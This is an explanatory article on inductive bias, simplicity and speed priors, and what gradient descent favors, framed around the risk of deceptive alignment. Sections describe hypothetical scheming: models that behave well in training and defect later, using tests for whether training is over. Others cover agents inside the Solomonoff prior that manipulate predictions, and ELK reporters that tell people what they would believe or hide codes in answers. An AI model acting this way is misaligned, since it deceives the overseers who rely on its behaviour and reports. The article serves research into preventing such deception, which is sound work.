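# Inductive bias in AI safety: simplicity priors, speed priors and what gradient descent favors

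## What is an inductive bias, and what are simplicity and speed priors?

An inductive bias is whatever leads a learner to choose one rule over another when both fit its training data. AI safety researchers have borrowed the term from machine learning for a dispute about deception. Developers train a model on examples of the behavior they want, but more than one kind of model can produce that behavior. One kind shares the developers' aims, while another behaves well during training to serve a different aim. If both fit the training data equally well, the inductive bias determines which one training produces.

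AISafety.info, a website that publishes introductions to AI safety, gives an everyday example. Someone logs their energy level for a few days, joins the points with straight lines, and extends the outermost lines to predict the future. The curve is roughly right between the logged points, but beyond them it rises or falls forever, although a person's energy goes up and down. Logging more points does not fix this, because the straight lines beyond the data come from the method, which cannot produce a cycle that continues indefinitely.

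### Why a learner needs a bias

The standard definition of inductive bias comes from *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, a 1980 technical report by Tom Mitchell, a computer scientist then at Rutgers University. He defined a bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the examples (quoted in Gordon and desJardins, 1995, *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*). Mitchell also proved that a learner with no bias can only memorize the labels it has seen and has no basis for labeling anything else.

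The proof is a matter of counting, and a breakfast example that Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, use for a related result shows how it goes. Three yes-or-no features describe a bowl of oatmeal: whether it is hot, whether it is bright in color and whether it reeks. That makes eight possible bowls, each of them either tasty (T) or not (N). Suppose the learner has tried five of the eight and none was tasty. Three bowls remain, and there are eight ways to label them, all of which agree with everything the learner has seen:

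| Untried bowl | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, dull, reeking | N | N | N | N | T | T | T | T |
| Hot, bright, not reeking | N | N | T | T | N | N | T | T |
| Hot, bright, reeking | N | T | N | T | N | T | N | T |

The eight labelings split four to four in every row. An unbiased learner can reject a labeling only if it contradicts the data, so it has to keep all eight and has no basis for predicting whether an untried bowl is tasty. The split would be even with other numbers too, because every labeling that makes a given untried bowl tasty has a counterpart that differs only on that bowl, and no experience with other bowls can distinguish the two.

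An example with five binary features shows what a strong bias does. The features yield 32 possible cases and therefore 2^32 possible classes of cases, a little over four billion. Suppose the learner can only use rules that, for each feature, either fix its value or ignore it. With three options per feature, there are 243 such rules. If the cases 10110 and 10011 both belong to the class, the rule must ignore the third and fifth features, where the two cases differ. Eight rules cover both cases, and all eight also cover 10010 and 10111, so the learner can infer that these belong to the class without having seen them. However, it can never learn a class such as "exactly one of the first two features is present", because none of the 243 rules can express it.

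A restricted language of this kind excludes some hypotheses entirely. A bias can also leave every hypothesis available and only rank them. Gordon and desJardins call the first kind representational and the second procedural, and illustrate the choice between them with toy blocks. A small blue cube stays put on a table and a small red sphere rolls off. A learner that prefers explanations by size and color concludes that small blue blocks are stable, while a learner whose language contains only shape concludes that cubes are. Both conclusions fit this evidence, but a small blue sphere that rolled off would refute the first. That learner could still recover by considering shape, which its bias only ranked lower.

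Biases that rank solutions matter more for modern networks. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues for these "soft" biases, which let a model represent almost any solution but steer it toward some of them. *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity* (2026) lists the usual ways to introduce them, including extra terms in the training objective and connections that skip layers.

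A bias can be strong and still be wrong. *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning* (1982), by Paul Utgoff and Mitchell, sketches programs that change their own bias. If no rule in such a program's language fits a set of correctly labeled examples, the language must be at fault, so the program adds a term to it. In the paper's worked example, about solving integrals, the missing term was "odd integer".

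### The no-free-lunch theorems

In the 1990s David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer turned the tie into a family of theorems about supervised learning, which is learning from labeled examples. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) give a simple version in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*. If there are finitely many cases and K possible labels, and every way of labeling the cases is equally likely, then any algorithm, after any training, has an expected error rate of (K − 1)/K on the cases it has not seen. With two labels that is one half, the same as guessing by coin flip. This is because the labels of the seen cases carry no information about the others, so each possible label of an unseen case keeps its initial probability of 1/K.

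The no-free-lunch theorem assumes that all possible labelings of the data are equally likely. Lattimore and Hutter argue that the result depends on this assumption, in reply to readers who conclude from the theorem that no learning algorithm is better than any other. Under the assumption, after a thousand years of blue skies, a green sky tomorrow is exactly as likely as a blue one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object more strongly that assuming a uniform distribution over labelings means assuming that learning is impossible.

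In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) used compression to test whether real labels look like a uniform random draw. Random labels almost never compress; the chance that any program can shorten a string of random bits by 21 bits or more is at most about one in a million. They trained networks on a range of tabular datasets and two standard collections of labeled images, then used each network to encode the labels it had learned. They included the compressed network and the code needed to unpack it in the total size. For both image collections and most of the tabular datasets, the total was far below the size of the raw labels, which would practically never happen if the labels were drawn uniformly at random.

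This refutes the claim that all algorithms are equal in practice. Any procedure that goes from data alone to conclusions still has a built-in bias, as Mitchell argued and Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept. But the compression results give a reason to think that one very general bias, toward regular and compressible patterns, suits many problems.

### Short programs and fast programs

To state that bias exactly, theorists treat each hypothesis as a computer program. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that prints it on some fixed universal machine, meaning a computer that can run any program. A string of a million 1s has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a record of a million coin tosses very likely needs a program about a million bits long. Switching to a different universal machine changes a string's complexity by at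 most a constant that doesn't depend on the string, though that constant can matter a lot for short strings. No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string.

A prior is the weight that each hypothesis has before any data arrive, and a simplicity prior gives shorter programs more weight. The standard version, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, gives a program of L bits the weight 2^-L. This is the probability of producing the program by tossing a coin for each bit, so a particular 20-bit program has weight 2^-20. The prior probability of a string is the total weight of all the programs whose output begins with it. To predict, one discards the programs that the observations contradict and averages the predictions of the rest in proportion to their weights.

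Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, derives a guarantee for this scheme that holds for weighted mixtures of predictors in general. Each predictor receives a penalty of −log p for each outcome, where p is the probability it gave that outcome. The mixture's total penalty exceeds any member's by at most the negative logarithm of that member's initial weight. For a member with weight 2^-20, the excess is at most 20 bits, however long the sequence.

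However, no computer can carry out the scheme, and Sterkenburg traces the obstacle to the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument that no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. Given any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by choosing, at each step, a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of one half or less. This sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it. Sterkenburg concludes that Solomonoff's approach does not deliver a universal learner.

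A simplicity prior can also mislead when the training data are badly chosen. Lattimore and Hutter consider the sixteen strings of four bits, each labeled with its own first bit. If the learner trains only on the eight strings that begin with 0, every training label is 0. The simplest rule that fits is then probably "always 0", which is wrong on all eight of the other strings. Choosing the training strings by coin toss would almost certainly prevent this mistake.

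Solomonoff's weights don't depend on running time. A 20-bit program that needs a century to print its answer gets the same weight as one that prints it at once. A speed prior corrects this by also lowering a program's weight the longer it runs. The simplest way to do this comes from Leonid Levin, who scored a program by its length plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time. For a program of L bits, the corresponding weight is 2^-L divided by the number of steps, so doubling the running time lowers the weight as much as adding one bit to the program. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) builds a prior directly from this weight.

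Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose paper on the "speed prior" appeared in 2002, arrived at his version by another road. He started from a postulate, which Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, restates: all the data that no method can compute within time t should together have a probability at most inversely proportional to t. His construction is a game of chance, set out in his earlier report *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000):

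1. Toss a coin until it lands heads. If that took i tosses, the budget is 2^i steps.
2. Run the machine. Whenever it asks for the next bit of its program, toss the coin to supply the bit, and cut the budget in half.
3. Stop when the steps taken exceed the budget.

The speed prior of a string is the probability that the output of this game begins with it. Because step 2 halves the budget, this prior penalizes a program's length twice, rather than once as Levin's weight does. A program of length L that runs for T steps halves the budget L times, so 2^i must be at least 2^L × T, and the chance of a budget that large is about 2^(-L) / T. The coin must also spell out the program's L bits, which has a further chance of 2^(-L). Multiplying these gives 2^(-2L) / T, and Filan and colleagues prove that Schmidhuber's prior has this form up to a constant factor.

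Comparing two programs that fit the same data shows how much the choice of prior matters. Program A is short but slow, like a search that works out its answer from scratch. Program B is longer but faster, like a program that has stored part of the answer in advance.

| | Program A | Program B | Favored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 20 bits | 30 bits | |
| Running time | 2^30 steps | 2^10 steps | |
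| Solomonoff's weight | 2^-20 | 2^-30 | A, by 1,024 to 1 |
| Levin's weight | 2^-50 | 2^-40 | B, by 1,024 to 1 |
| Schmidhuber's weight | about 2^-70 | about 2^-70 | neither |

The term "speed prior" thus refers to more than one prior, and a claim about what it favors may hold for Levin's weights but not for Schmidhuber's. Unlike Solomonoff's weights, both can be calculated by a computer, although Filan and colleagues show that neither calculation finishes in polynomial time, the usual standard for feasibility. They also show that penalizing slow programs reduces accuracy only slightly when the data come from a fast process. On a deterministic sequence that some program can compute in polynomial time, the number of errors grows only with the logarithm of the sequence's length.

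### What safety writers mean by the term

A neural network is a large formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers set these using stochastic gradient descent (SGD), rather than choosing a network from a list of programs ranked by prior weight. SGD takes a small random sample of the data, calculates how the error on that sample would change with each parameter, and shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the error. It repeats this many times. None of these steps explicitly uses program length or running time, though SGD may still favor short or fast solutions.

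The possibility that worries safety researchers most is scheming, also known as deceptive alignment, in which a model performs well in training in order to gain power later, for aims its designers did not intend. Such a model could give the same answers in training as an honest one, in which case the data would not favor either. This is why Evan Hubinger and colleagues brought inductive bias into the debate over deception with *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019).

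Writers in that debate use the term for several things. Sometimes they mean an idealized prior over programs, usually Solomonoff's, and ask which kinds of programs would have the most weight in it. The claim that the Solomonoff prior is "malign" is about this mathematical object, not about any neural network. The argument is that some short programs might simulate agents with a stake in the predictions.

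Elsewhere, "inductive bias" refers to a tendency that researchers measure in real networks. AISafety.info, for example, reports that many kinds of network lean toward low-frequency functions, whose output varies slowly as the input changes, even before any training. The term can also refer to the path training takes, including what a model learns early on and which later solutions small steps can reach from there. If that order of events shapes the final model, even an accurate ranking of finished solutions will not predict the outcome.

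Sometimes the bias is a penalty that developers would add on purpose. The essay *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* proposes imposing a speed prior on training to make deceptive models very unlikely to form. The proposal relies on a conjecture about tasks that can be solved without deception.

An argument that is sound for one of these can fail for another. Solomonoff's weights favor program A over program B by 1,024 to 1, but that is no evidence that SGD would find A before B unless someone also shows that SGD favors solutions in roughly the same way.

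## Would choosing the shortest or fastest program keep out deceptive ones?

Suppose developers could always choose the shortest program that fits the data, or the fastest. In a 2016 blog post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that choosing by length would not keep out deception. In his view, the Solomonoff prior, an idealized prior that favors shorter programs, may be "malign" because some of its most heavily weighted programs contain agents who predict well in order to steer whoever relies on the predictions. Christiano later called the post "pretty unclear" in *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) sets out the argument in steps.

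### Agents inside short programs

Xu starts with the task of predicting what a person will type next. One program could simulate that person and the room around them. Another could simulate the whole universe from its beginning and pick out the typing. The second program needs vastly more computation, but the Solomonoff prior ignores that. It may also be shorter, because the universe's starting conditions may be easier to describe than a room with a human in it. A third program could simulate a different universe, simpler than ours, whose inhabitants simulate ours.

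Such a detour might not make a program longer, as Xu shows with an invented programming language. In this language, programmers have to type every character ten times, except inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write almost any program is to write one command that runs quoted text as ordinary Python, and put everything else in quotes. If the invented language had a security feature that Python lacks, nearly all of its shortest programs would bypass it.

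The argument continues as follows:

1. Very short programs can specify universes with simple laws. One example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules and can form very complex patterns.
2. In some of these universes, agents with goals evolve and gradually take control of their surroundings.
3. Each program also has to specify which part of its universe to read as output, such as the state of one cell at regular intervals. Agents who discover the laws of their universe can work out which places a short program would read, and take control of those places.
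4. There they write accurate predictions for some other universe in which people use the prior to make decisions. When an important decision comes up, they change the prediction to suit their own aims.

These agents have to compete with programs that simply predict, and Xu argues that they can do this by specializing. They only care about universes where someone makes important decisions using a version of the prior that gives the agents' own universe a short description. He guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a suitable version, and that one decision in a thousand is important. By concentrating on those cases, the agents multiply their weight there by between a billion and a trillion, which is equivalent to shortening their program by 30 to 40 bits.

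Xu also guesses how much of the program the agents' universe would take up. Programmers competing to write the shortest code have written the Game of Life in 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the language. He takes the smallest version, adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern on an eight-by-eight grid and 2 bytes for the reading rule, and gets about 16 bytes, or 10 to 1,000 to be safe. The observations that pick out one important decision would come to at least a million bytes, so any program that fits them must be long, and the agents' universe would be a very small part of it. The starting pattern is the weakest of these guesses. A 10-cell pattern can grow forever in the Game of Life, and a 12-cell pattern copies itself in a related game, but neither shows that 64 cells are enough for intelligent life to evolve.

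### Objections to the malign prior

Xu argues that a predictor can start out accurate and later turn malign without the switch adding to the program's length. The program only specifies a universe, and the agents in that universe arrive at the plan to switch by reasoning. Xu is responding to the objection that such a predictor must be longer than one that stays accurate, since it needs an instruction to switch.

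The agents' influence might also cancel out, if agents in different universes push the same decision in different directions. Xu answers that a program's weight falls exponentially with its length, so agents in the simplest universe where anyone cares about a decision could have most of the influence over it. Even a hundred equally influential civilizations might share the gains by each acting with a 1% chance. This second answer is less plausible, because it requires civilizations that can never communicate to keep to the same deal.

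The agents would also need enormous amounts of computing power to work out how other universes will use the prior, and they could use that power for things they value more. Xu points out that they would have to do this work roughly once and could gain influence in many universes, and that some universes have far more computing power than others. He accepts that how much computing power the work would take is an empirical question.

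Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, had a more basic doubt. If a sound method of weighing evidence gives a high probability to living in a simulation, then people should believe that too, and nobody has manipulated anything. Wyeth partly changed his mind because Solomonoff's weights ignore the fact that any predictor in our universe is a physical object, such as a computer or a brain. Under those weights, the data could just as well describe the inside of a star or a cloud of dust, so a hypothesis without manipulative agents needs extra bits to specify that the data come from a sensor on a particular robot. Agents who want to influence decisions would only simulate places where someone makes decisions, so a hypothesis that includes them already contains much of this information. The comparison then depends on whether the agents' laws of physics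 take more bits to describe than the robot's location, which Wyeth finds unclear.

He still sees many obstacles. The agents' universe must be simple, produce life fairly early and have the computing power for many simulations. Its inhabitants must also care a great deal about influencing other universes. They may have to coordinate with agents in other universes who are trying the same thing. These groups may find it hard to reason about each other, because no computer can calculate the Solomonoff prior exactly. Whoever uses the prior must also be able to reason about the agents, though probably only approximately. The hypothesis also loses weight over time, as important moments pass without interference. Wyeth guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'", and he is not sure that the question matters for alignment.

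David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, argues that simulators could influence a predictor even if it didn't favor short programs. In his story, humanity asks a superintelligent, honest oracle whether its president will look back with approval on a war against aliens, or on giving in to their demands. Ordinary evidence favors war. But the oracle reasons that simulations of such moments take few resources to run and probably far outnumber the real ones. It also reasons that most simulators have values closer to the aliens', and would show it an approving president only if it had recommended giving in. It therefore predicts that the president will approve of giving in. In the Solomonoff version, the simulation gets its weight from having a short description instead of from a large number of copies.

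If Matolcsi is right, replacing the simplicity prior would not remove the problem, because the main fault is in the question the humans asked. A decision matters far more in the real world than in a brief simulation, so he thinks they should have asked for probabilities weighted by the stakes. A review posted under Xu's essay also argues that the problem is not specific to Solomonoff's prior and could affect speed priors and neural networks. Both arguments assume a predictor that can reason about the whole range of possible universes, far more than most prediction tasks require. Matolcsi concedes that the argument probably makes no practical difference, at least for some time.

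### Penalizing slow programs

Christiano's agents need a great deal of computation before they can make any useful prediction, because they have to evolve, take control of their universe, discover its laws and simulate other universes. A speed prior lowers a program's weight for the computation these steps take. Xu thinks this might be enough for other programs to outweigh the ones that contain such agents, though a program simulating a universe whose agents develop very quickly could still have the most weight.

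The protection a speed penalty gives depends on how steep it is. Under Levin's weight, each doubling of the running time adds one bit to the penalty. A program that simulated a universe for 10^120 steps would be penalized by about 400 bits, or 50 bytes. A fast program that fits the same data would outrank it only if it were less than about 50 bytes longer, and a program that stores facts instead of computing them could easily be longer than that.

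Speed penalties also looked promising against a more ordinary kind of deception, by a trained model with its own goal. Such a model needs extra steps to work out whether it is still in training and what its designers want to see, while an honest model can start on the task immediately.

Christiano (2018), in *Open question*, turned this idea into a problem about Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates, such as AND and OR, with no loops. Each gate works once per input, so the number of gates measures both the length of the circuit's description and the amount of computation it does. Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could be a "daemon", an agent that solves the problem only because doing so serves some goal of its own. He suspected that it could not. If part of the circuit reasons about whether to predict well and concludes "yes", a smaller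 circuit could have the "yes" built in and would be unable to decide otherwise.

But a proof is hard to find, because the agent's reasoning might be scrambled as thoroughly as an encrypted message, and then no efficient procedure could find the part to cut out. Christiano also thought the question had little direct practical importance, because almost all realistic learning methods strongly favor simplicity.

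### A smallest circuit that searches

In 2019 Evan Hubinger argued that the smallest circuit can be deceptive after all, provided that a certain premise holds. The construction has four steps:

1. Take a varied set of tasks, each of which asks for something like "classify this image, given these labeled examples". Assume that the smallest circuit that reaches a given average score on the set works by learning: it searches for an algorithm that suits the task in front of it, and then runs that algorithm.
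2. Assume that on at least one of the tasks, this search finds a deceptive algorithm.
3. Combine the whole set into one large task that begins by drawing one of the original tasks at random.
4. The expected score on the large task equals the average score on the set, so the same circuit is the smallest one that reaches it. When the draw produces the bad task, this circuit finds and runs a deceptive algorithm.

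Christiano's trimming argument does not rule this out, because the circuit itself is searching for an algorithm that works, not scheming. A fast search does not generally find the fastest algorithm. In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger argues that it will settle on whatever is easiest to reach, which is likely to be something simple. Penalizing the outer circuit's size could therefore bring back a simplicity bias inside it, along with the risks of that bias.

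The mathematics in steps 3 and 4 would work for any property, not just deception, so the conclusion depends on the two assumptions. Critics mostly attack the first. Developers use machine learning because they can't write the direct solution. The smallest circuit doesn't have to be one that anyone could write, so it could have the results of the search built in. In the extreme case it would be a giant table of answers. Hubinger replies that such a table grows with every task, while a learning procedure stays the same size. This reply is stronger for circuits than for ordinary programs, because a program can skip the parts of a table it doesn't need, while a circuit has to include gates for all of them. Critics answer that a good set of built-in rules of thumb might be smaller than either the table or the learning procedure.

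They also doubt that the search would avoid the size penalty, because the circuit has to run the algorithm it finds, and the gates for that count toward its size. Hubinger's construction therefore shows that a small circuit is not guaranteed to be honest, but not how often the smallest circuit for a real task would be deceptive.

### Combining speed with simplicity

A penalty on both length and running time might still favor honest models. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) makes this case by comparing an honest model with two deceptive ones:

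| Model | What it stores | Length | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | A goal close to the one its designers intend | Baseline | Baseline |
| Simple deceptive | A very simple goal of its own | Shorter | Longer |
| Fast deceptive | Both goals, and a test for whether training is over | Slightly longer | Slightly longer |

The fast deceptive model might check, for example, whether anyone has yet factored a particular very large number. It is slightly longer and slightly slower than the honest model. The simple deceptive model is shorter than the honest model because it doesn't store the designers' goal, but it is slower because it has to work out on every run that it should please them and how to do so. Whether it beats the honest model depends on how many extra steps cancel out one saved bit.

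The essay argues that storing a fact usually takes less computation than working it out again, since any search has to consider wrong answers along with the right one. The author calls this a vague intuition. This advantage would not be enough at Levin's exchange rate, where saving 30 bits makes up for running a billion times longer. The essay therefore recommends a much stricter limit, which gives the model very few passes through its network for each action and allows more only until it performs well. The limit would stop working if the model could carry memories from one task to the next, because it could then work out its strategy once and reuse it. The limit also does not address a model that picks up a bad goal early in training and then acts to protect that goal.

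*Training trace priors and speed priors* discusses a different penalty, aimed at a deceptive program's test for whether training is over. It would penalize any circuit in which some gate gives the same output throughout training. In the simplest case, a decision to defect would be such a gate, outputting "false" during training and "true" afterwards.

Strong speed penalties may also make models less capable. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* quotes an objection from Hubinger based on double descent, an observed pattern in which performance on new data first improves as networks get larger, then worsens, then improves again. Performance is worst when the network is only just large enough to fit its training data perfectly. Larger networks need more computation, so choosing the fastest network that fits the data means choosing one near that worst point. The essay replies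 that a moderate penalty would do little harm and would let developers train on more examples with the same amount of computation. Filan and colleagues' result that speed priors lose little accuracy does not resolve this disagreement, because it concerns predictors that average over many programs, while Hubinger's objection is about choosing a single small network.

### Penalties meant to favor honest answers

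Developers also face the problem of choosing between an honest and a dishonest model that fit the data equally well when they ask an AI what it knows. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, forecasts what the cameras will show after any sequence of actions. Some actions would let a thief take the diamond while making the cameras show it still in place. To forecast that picture correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its internal state. The developers therefore train another part, the reporter, to read this state and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

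The report describes two reporters that training might produce. The "direct translator" finds the parts of the predictor's state that represent the diamond and translates them into human terms. The "human simulator" works out what a person would believe after watching the predicted video and answers with that. Developers can only train the reporter on cases where people know the right answer, and the two agree in those cases. They disagree when a person couldn't notice the tampering, which is when an honest answer matters most.

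More training data of the same kind cannot separate the two, so the report considers adding penalties to the training objective. It tests each proposal by looking for any conceivable situation in which the proposal would fail. A counterexample shows that a penalty is not guaranteed to work, even if the situation is unlikely.

One proposal was to penalize complexity, because the direct translator seems simpler than the human simulator. The translator only needs to specify where the predictor represents each human concept, while the simulator has to contain a full model of how people understand the world, including how they draw conclusions from what they see. However, the translator may need to grow with the predictor, while the simulator's size depends only on the human model. If the predictor describes the world in terms of atoms or physical fields, the rule for turning its state into "there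 are two people in the room" could be very long. For a complex enough predictor, the human simulator is simpler than the direct translator, so the penalty favors the dishonest option.

The other proposal was to penalize computation time. To answer a question, the human simulator has to reason through the whole human model, whereas the translator can look up something that the predictor has already computed. A large predictor is a problem here too, because if its state has ten trillion variables and an answer depends on many of them, even looking it up takes a lot of computation. The translator could still be faster if imitating human reasoning took enough computation, but the counterexample is that the training questions might not be hard enough to require that much. Including very hard questions does not necessarily help, because both reporters might be unable to answer them, as with a question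 about the contents of an encrypted message.

Christiano and colleagues considered the time penalty more promising than the strategies they had examined earlier, because a well-designed set of training questions might give the translator a lasting advantage. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* is more doubtful, arguing that a speed prior weighs a reporter's computation against its complexity. Unless the two are balanced very carefully, it argues, the human simulator could win, because the translator's complexity has no clear upper limit.

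The report also proposed penalizing a reporter for how much of the predictor's work it relies on. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has determined that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator has to wait for the finished video. The counterexample is a robber who tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond in place, and who will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. After the tampering, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether the robber will take it is still undecided. A reporter trained to answer early could therefore say "safe" before the theft has been decided.

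The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (2022) describes the responses to a contest for better ideas, which drew 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes. Several proposals penalized a reporter for using too many of the predictor's internal values, and failed in much the same way as in the robber example. Others rewarded a reporter whose answers helped a second AI with some task. A dishonest reporter could earn that reward by hiding a code in its answers to questions that people cannot check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon.

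Other proposals compressed the predictor's state before passing it to the reporter, to try to keep the facts but remove the details needed to guess what a person would believe. In principle, the best compression might still rely on a simulation of human beliefs. The Alignment Research Center accepted that the proposal makes dishonest reporting harder, but it was not sure that any computer could do this compression in a reasonable time.

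## What do networks trained by gradient descent favor?

In real neural networks, the bias could come from the network's design or from how SGD updates its parameters. A bias from the design would remain if developers switched to another training method.

### What random parameters compute

To isolate the network's own contribution from that of training, researchers draw every parameter at random and record which function the untrained network computes. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) introduced the term "parameter-function map" for the mapping from each setting of the parameters to the function it produces. Many settings can produce the same function, and a function produced by more settings is more likely to come up in a random draw.

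A Boolean function takes a string of bits and returns a single bit. With seven input bits there are 128 possible inputs, so a list of 128 answers describes a function completely, and there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) such lists. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) drew 100 million random parameter settings for a ten-layer network that computes these functions. They scored each function's complexity with a Lempel-Ziv measure, a computable substitute for Kolmogorov complexity that gives repetitive lists a low score.

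Simple functions came up many times in the 100 million draws. If every function were equally likely, a particular simple function, such as "always 0", would almost certainly never have appeared. A function with score K had a probability of at most about 2^(−aK + b), where a and b are constants for the network. This bound falls exponentially with K, much as Solomonoff's weights fall exponentially with length.

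A general argument about input-output maps predicts this formula, but it only gives the direction of any bias and doesn't prove that there is one. *Neural Networks Are a priori Biased Towards Boolean Functions with Low Entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) proves a bias for the perceptron, one of the simplest networks. A perceptron multiplies each input bit by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the sum is positive. The paper proves that with n input bits and randomly drawn weights, the number of inputs for which the perceptron outputs 1 is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2^n − 1. The proof first draws the sizes of the weights and then their signs. There are 2^n equally likely patterns of signs, and each pattern gives a different number of 1s.

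With seven input bits, "always 0" therefore has a probability of 1/128 by itself. Seven functions answer 1 to exactly one input, and they share another 1/128. Far more functions answer 1 to about half of the inputs, so each is much less likely on average. The theorem thus implies a bias toward lopsided functions, which tend to be simple. The same paper proves that adding layers makes this bias stronger, at least in infinitely wide networks with ReLU units, a common type.

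The strength of the bias can also depend on how large the random weights are. In networks whose units use the smooth "tanh" curve, large weights lead to a chaotic regime, where Mingard, Rees and colleagues found that the bias weakens but doesn't vanish. When they raised the spread of the weights from 1 to 8, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. But the number of functions roughly doubles with each additional bit of complexity. At a spread of 1, probability falls fast enough with complexity to cancel out this growth, so a random draw is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. At a spread of 8, probability falls too slowly to cancel it out, so most draws are complex.

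This difference persisted after training. The researchers trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. When the target function was simple, the network with the stronger bias made far fewer errors. When it was very complex, both did badly. A learner that picked at random from all the functions that fit the training data did no better than chance, as expected from the no-free-lunch theorems.

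### Does SGD add a bias of its own?

One way to train a network is to draw parameters at random, discard every setting that gets a training example wrong, and keep the rest. This is a form of Bayesian learning, because it rules out functions that don't fit the data and leaves the relative weights of the others unchanged. It would take far too long for a large network, but it defines how likely each function would be if training added no bias of its own. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) compared these probabilities with how often real training produces each function.

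In their main experiment, the researchers trained a network to tell even from odd handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard image collection. They trained it on 10,000 images a million times, from different random starting points, and recorded how it labeled 100 test images each time. They counted each possible set of 100 labels as one function, which gives about 10^30 possible functions. For the Bayesian side, they used a Gaussian process, an approximation that becomes exact for infinitely wide networks.

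The two sets of probabilities usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability in both sets. The average error on test images was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Bayesian learner. The results were similar for clothing images, film reviews and radar data, and for several variants of SGD. The paper concludes that most of the bias is already in the parameter-function map, and that changes to settings such as the optimizer have smaller effects. A large gap between the two sets of probabilities would have counted against this claim.

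The experiment could miss differences that matter to safety, because it counts two networks as the same function when they agree on 100 ordinary test images, even if they would behave differently on unusual inputs. The researchers also couldn't measure how often SGD finds functions with many errors, because these are too rare to appear even in a million runs.

A more direct test is to find networks without gradients. *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (Chiang et al., 2023) did this by guessing parameters at random until a network classified every training example correctly. With very small training sets, these networks did about as well on new examples as networks trained with SGD. This supports the "volume hypothesis" that solutions that generalize well take up much more of the parameter space than solutions that don't.

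Peleg and Hein disputed the result in 2024, arguing that it came from how Chiang and colleagues had initialized the networks and scaled the loss. In their own tests, with up to 32 examples, guessing did worse than SGD. Yang and colleagues (2026) used more data and found that typical solutions often matched or beat SGD. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement.

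They studied networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1, and estimated how many of the weight settings that fit all the training examples reach each level of test accuracy. Guessing weights at random would have taken too long, so they used a random walk that flips a few weights at a time and avoids levels of accuracy it has already visited often. Some walks ran for more than 600 hours. The table compares the most common accuracy among perfectly fitting networks with the accuracy after gradient descent, for the smallest of their three designs.

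| Training examples | MNIST, random | MNIST, gradient descent | Clothing images, random | Clothing images, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Gradient descent's lead on MNIST shrank from 30 percentage points to under 14 but did not disappear. The trend had exceptions. For a deeper network on MNIST, the lead grew from 8 to 13 points when the number of examples rose from 300 to 600. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) argues that adding data changes which solutions take up the most space, which may partly explain why the lead depends on the amount of data.

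The effect of a network's shape is also unsettled. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky (2025) proved for a simplified model that random sampling generalizes worse as the network gets wider and better as it gets deeper. But in the experiments of Pakman and colleagues, wider networks did better under random sampling.

Together, these results suggest that the network's design supplies much of the bias, and that gradient descent adds substantially to it when data are scarce. All of them come from networks far smaller than a modern language model.

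### How the bias changes with the setup

The choice of optimizer can change the kind of rule a network learns. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared plain gradient descent with Adam, a variant that rescales each parameter's step and is the usual choice for language models. In their artificial data, one class forms a single cluster on the left, and the other forms two clusters on the right, one high and one low. The best boundary between the classes is bent. Networks trained with plain gradient descent learned a straight boundary that used only the horizontal position, whereas those trained with Adam learned a bent one that used both coordinates. Vasudeva and colleagues proved this difference for a simplified version of Adam. Networks trained with Adam also did better on several standard datasets in which an easy but unreliable clue competes with the real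 one. Results about the simplicity bias of stochastic gradient descent may therefore overstate the bias of models trained with Adam.

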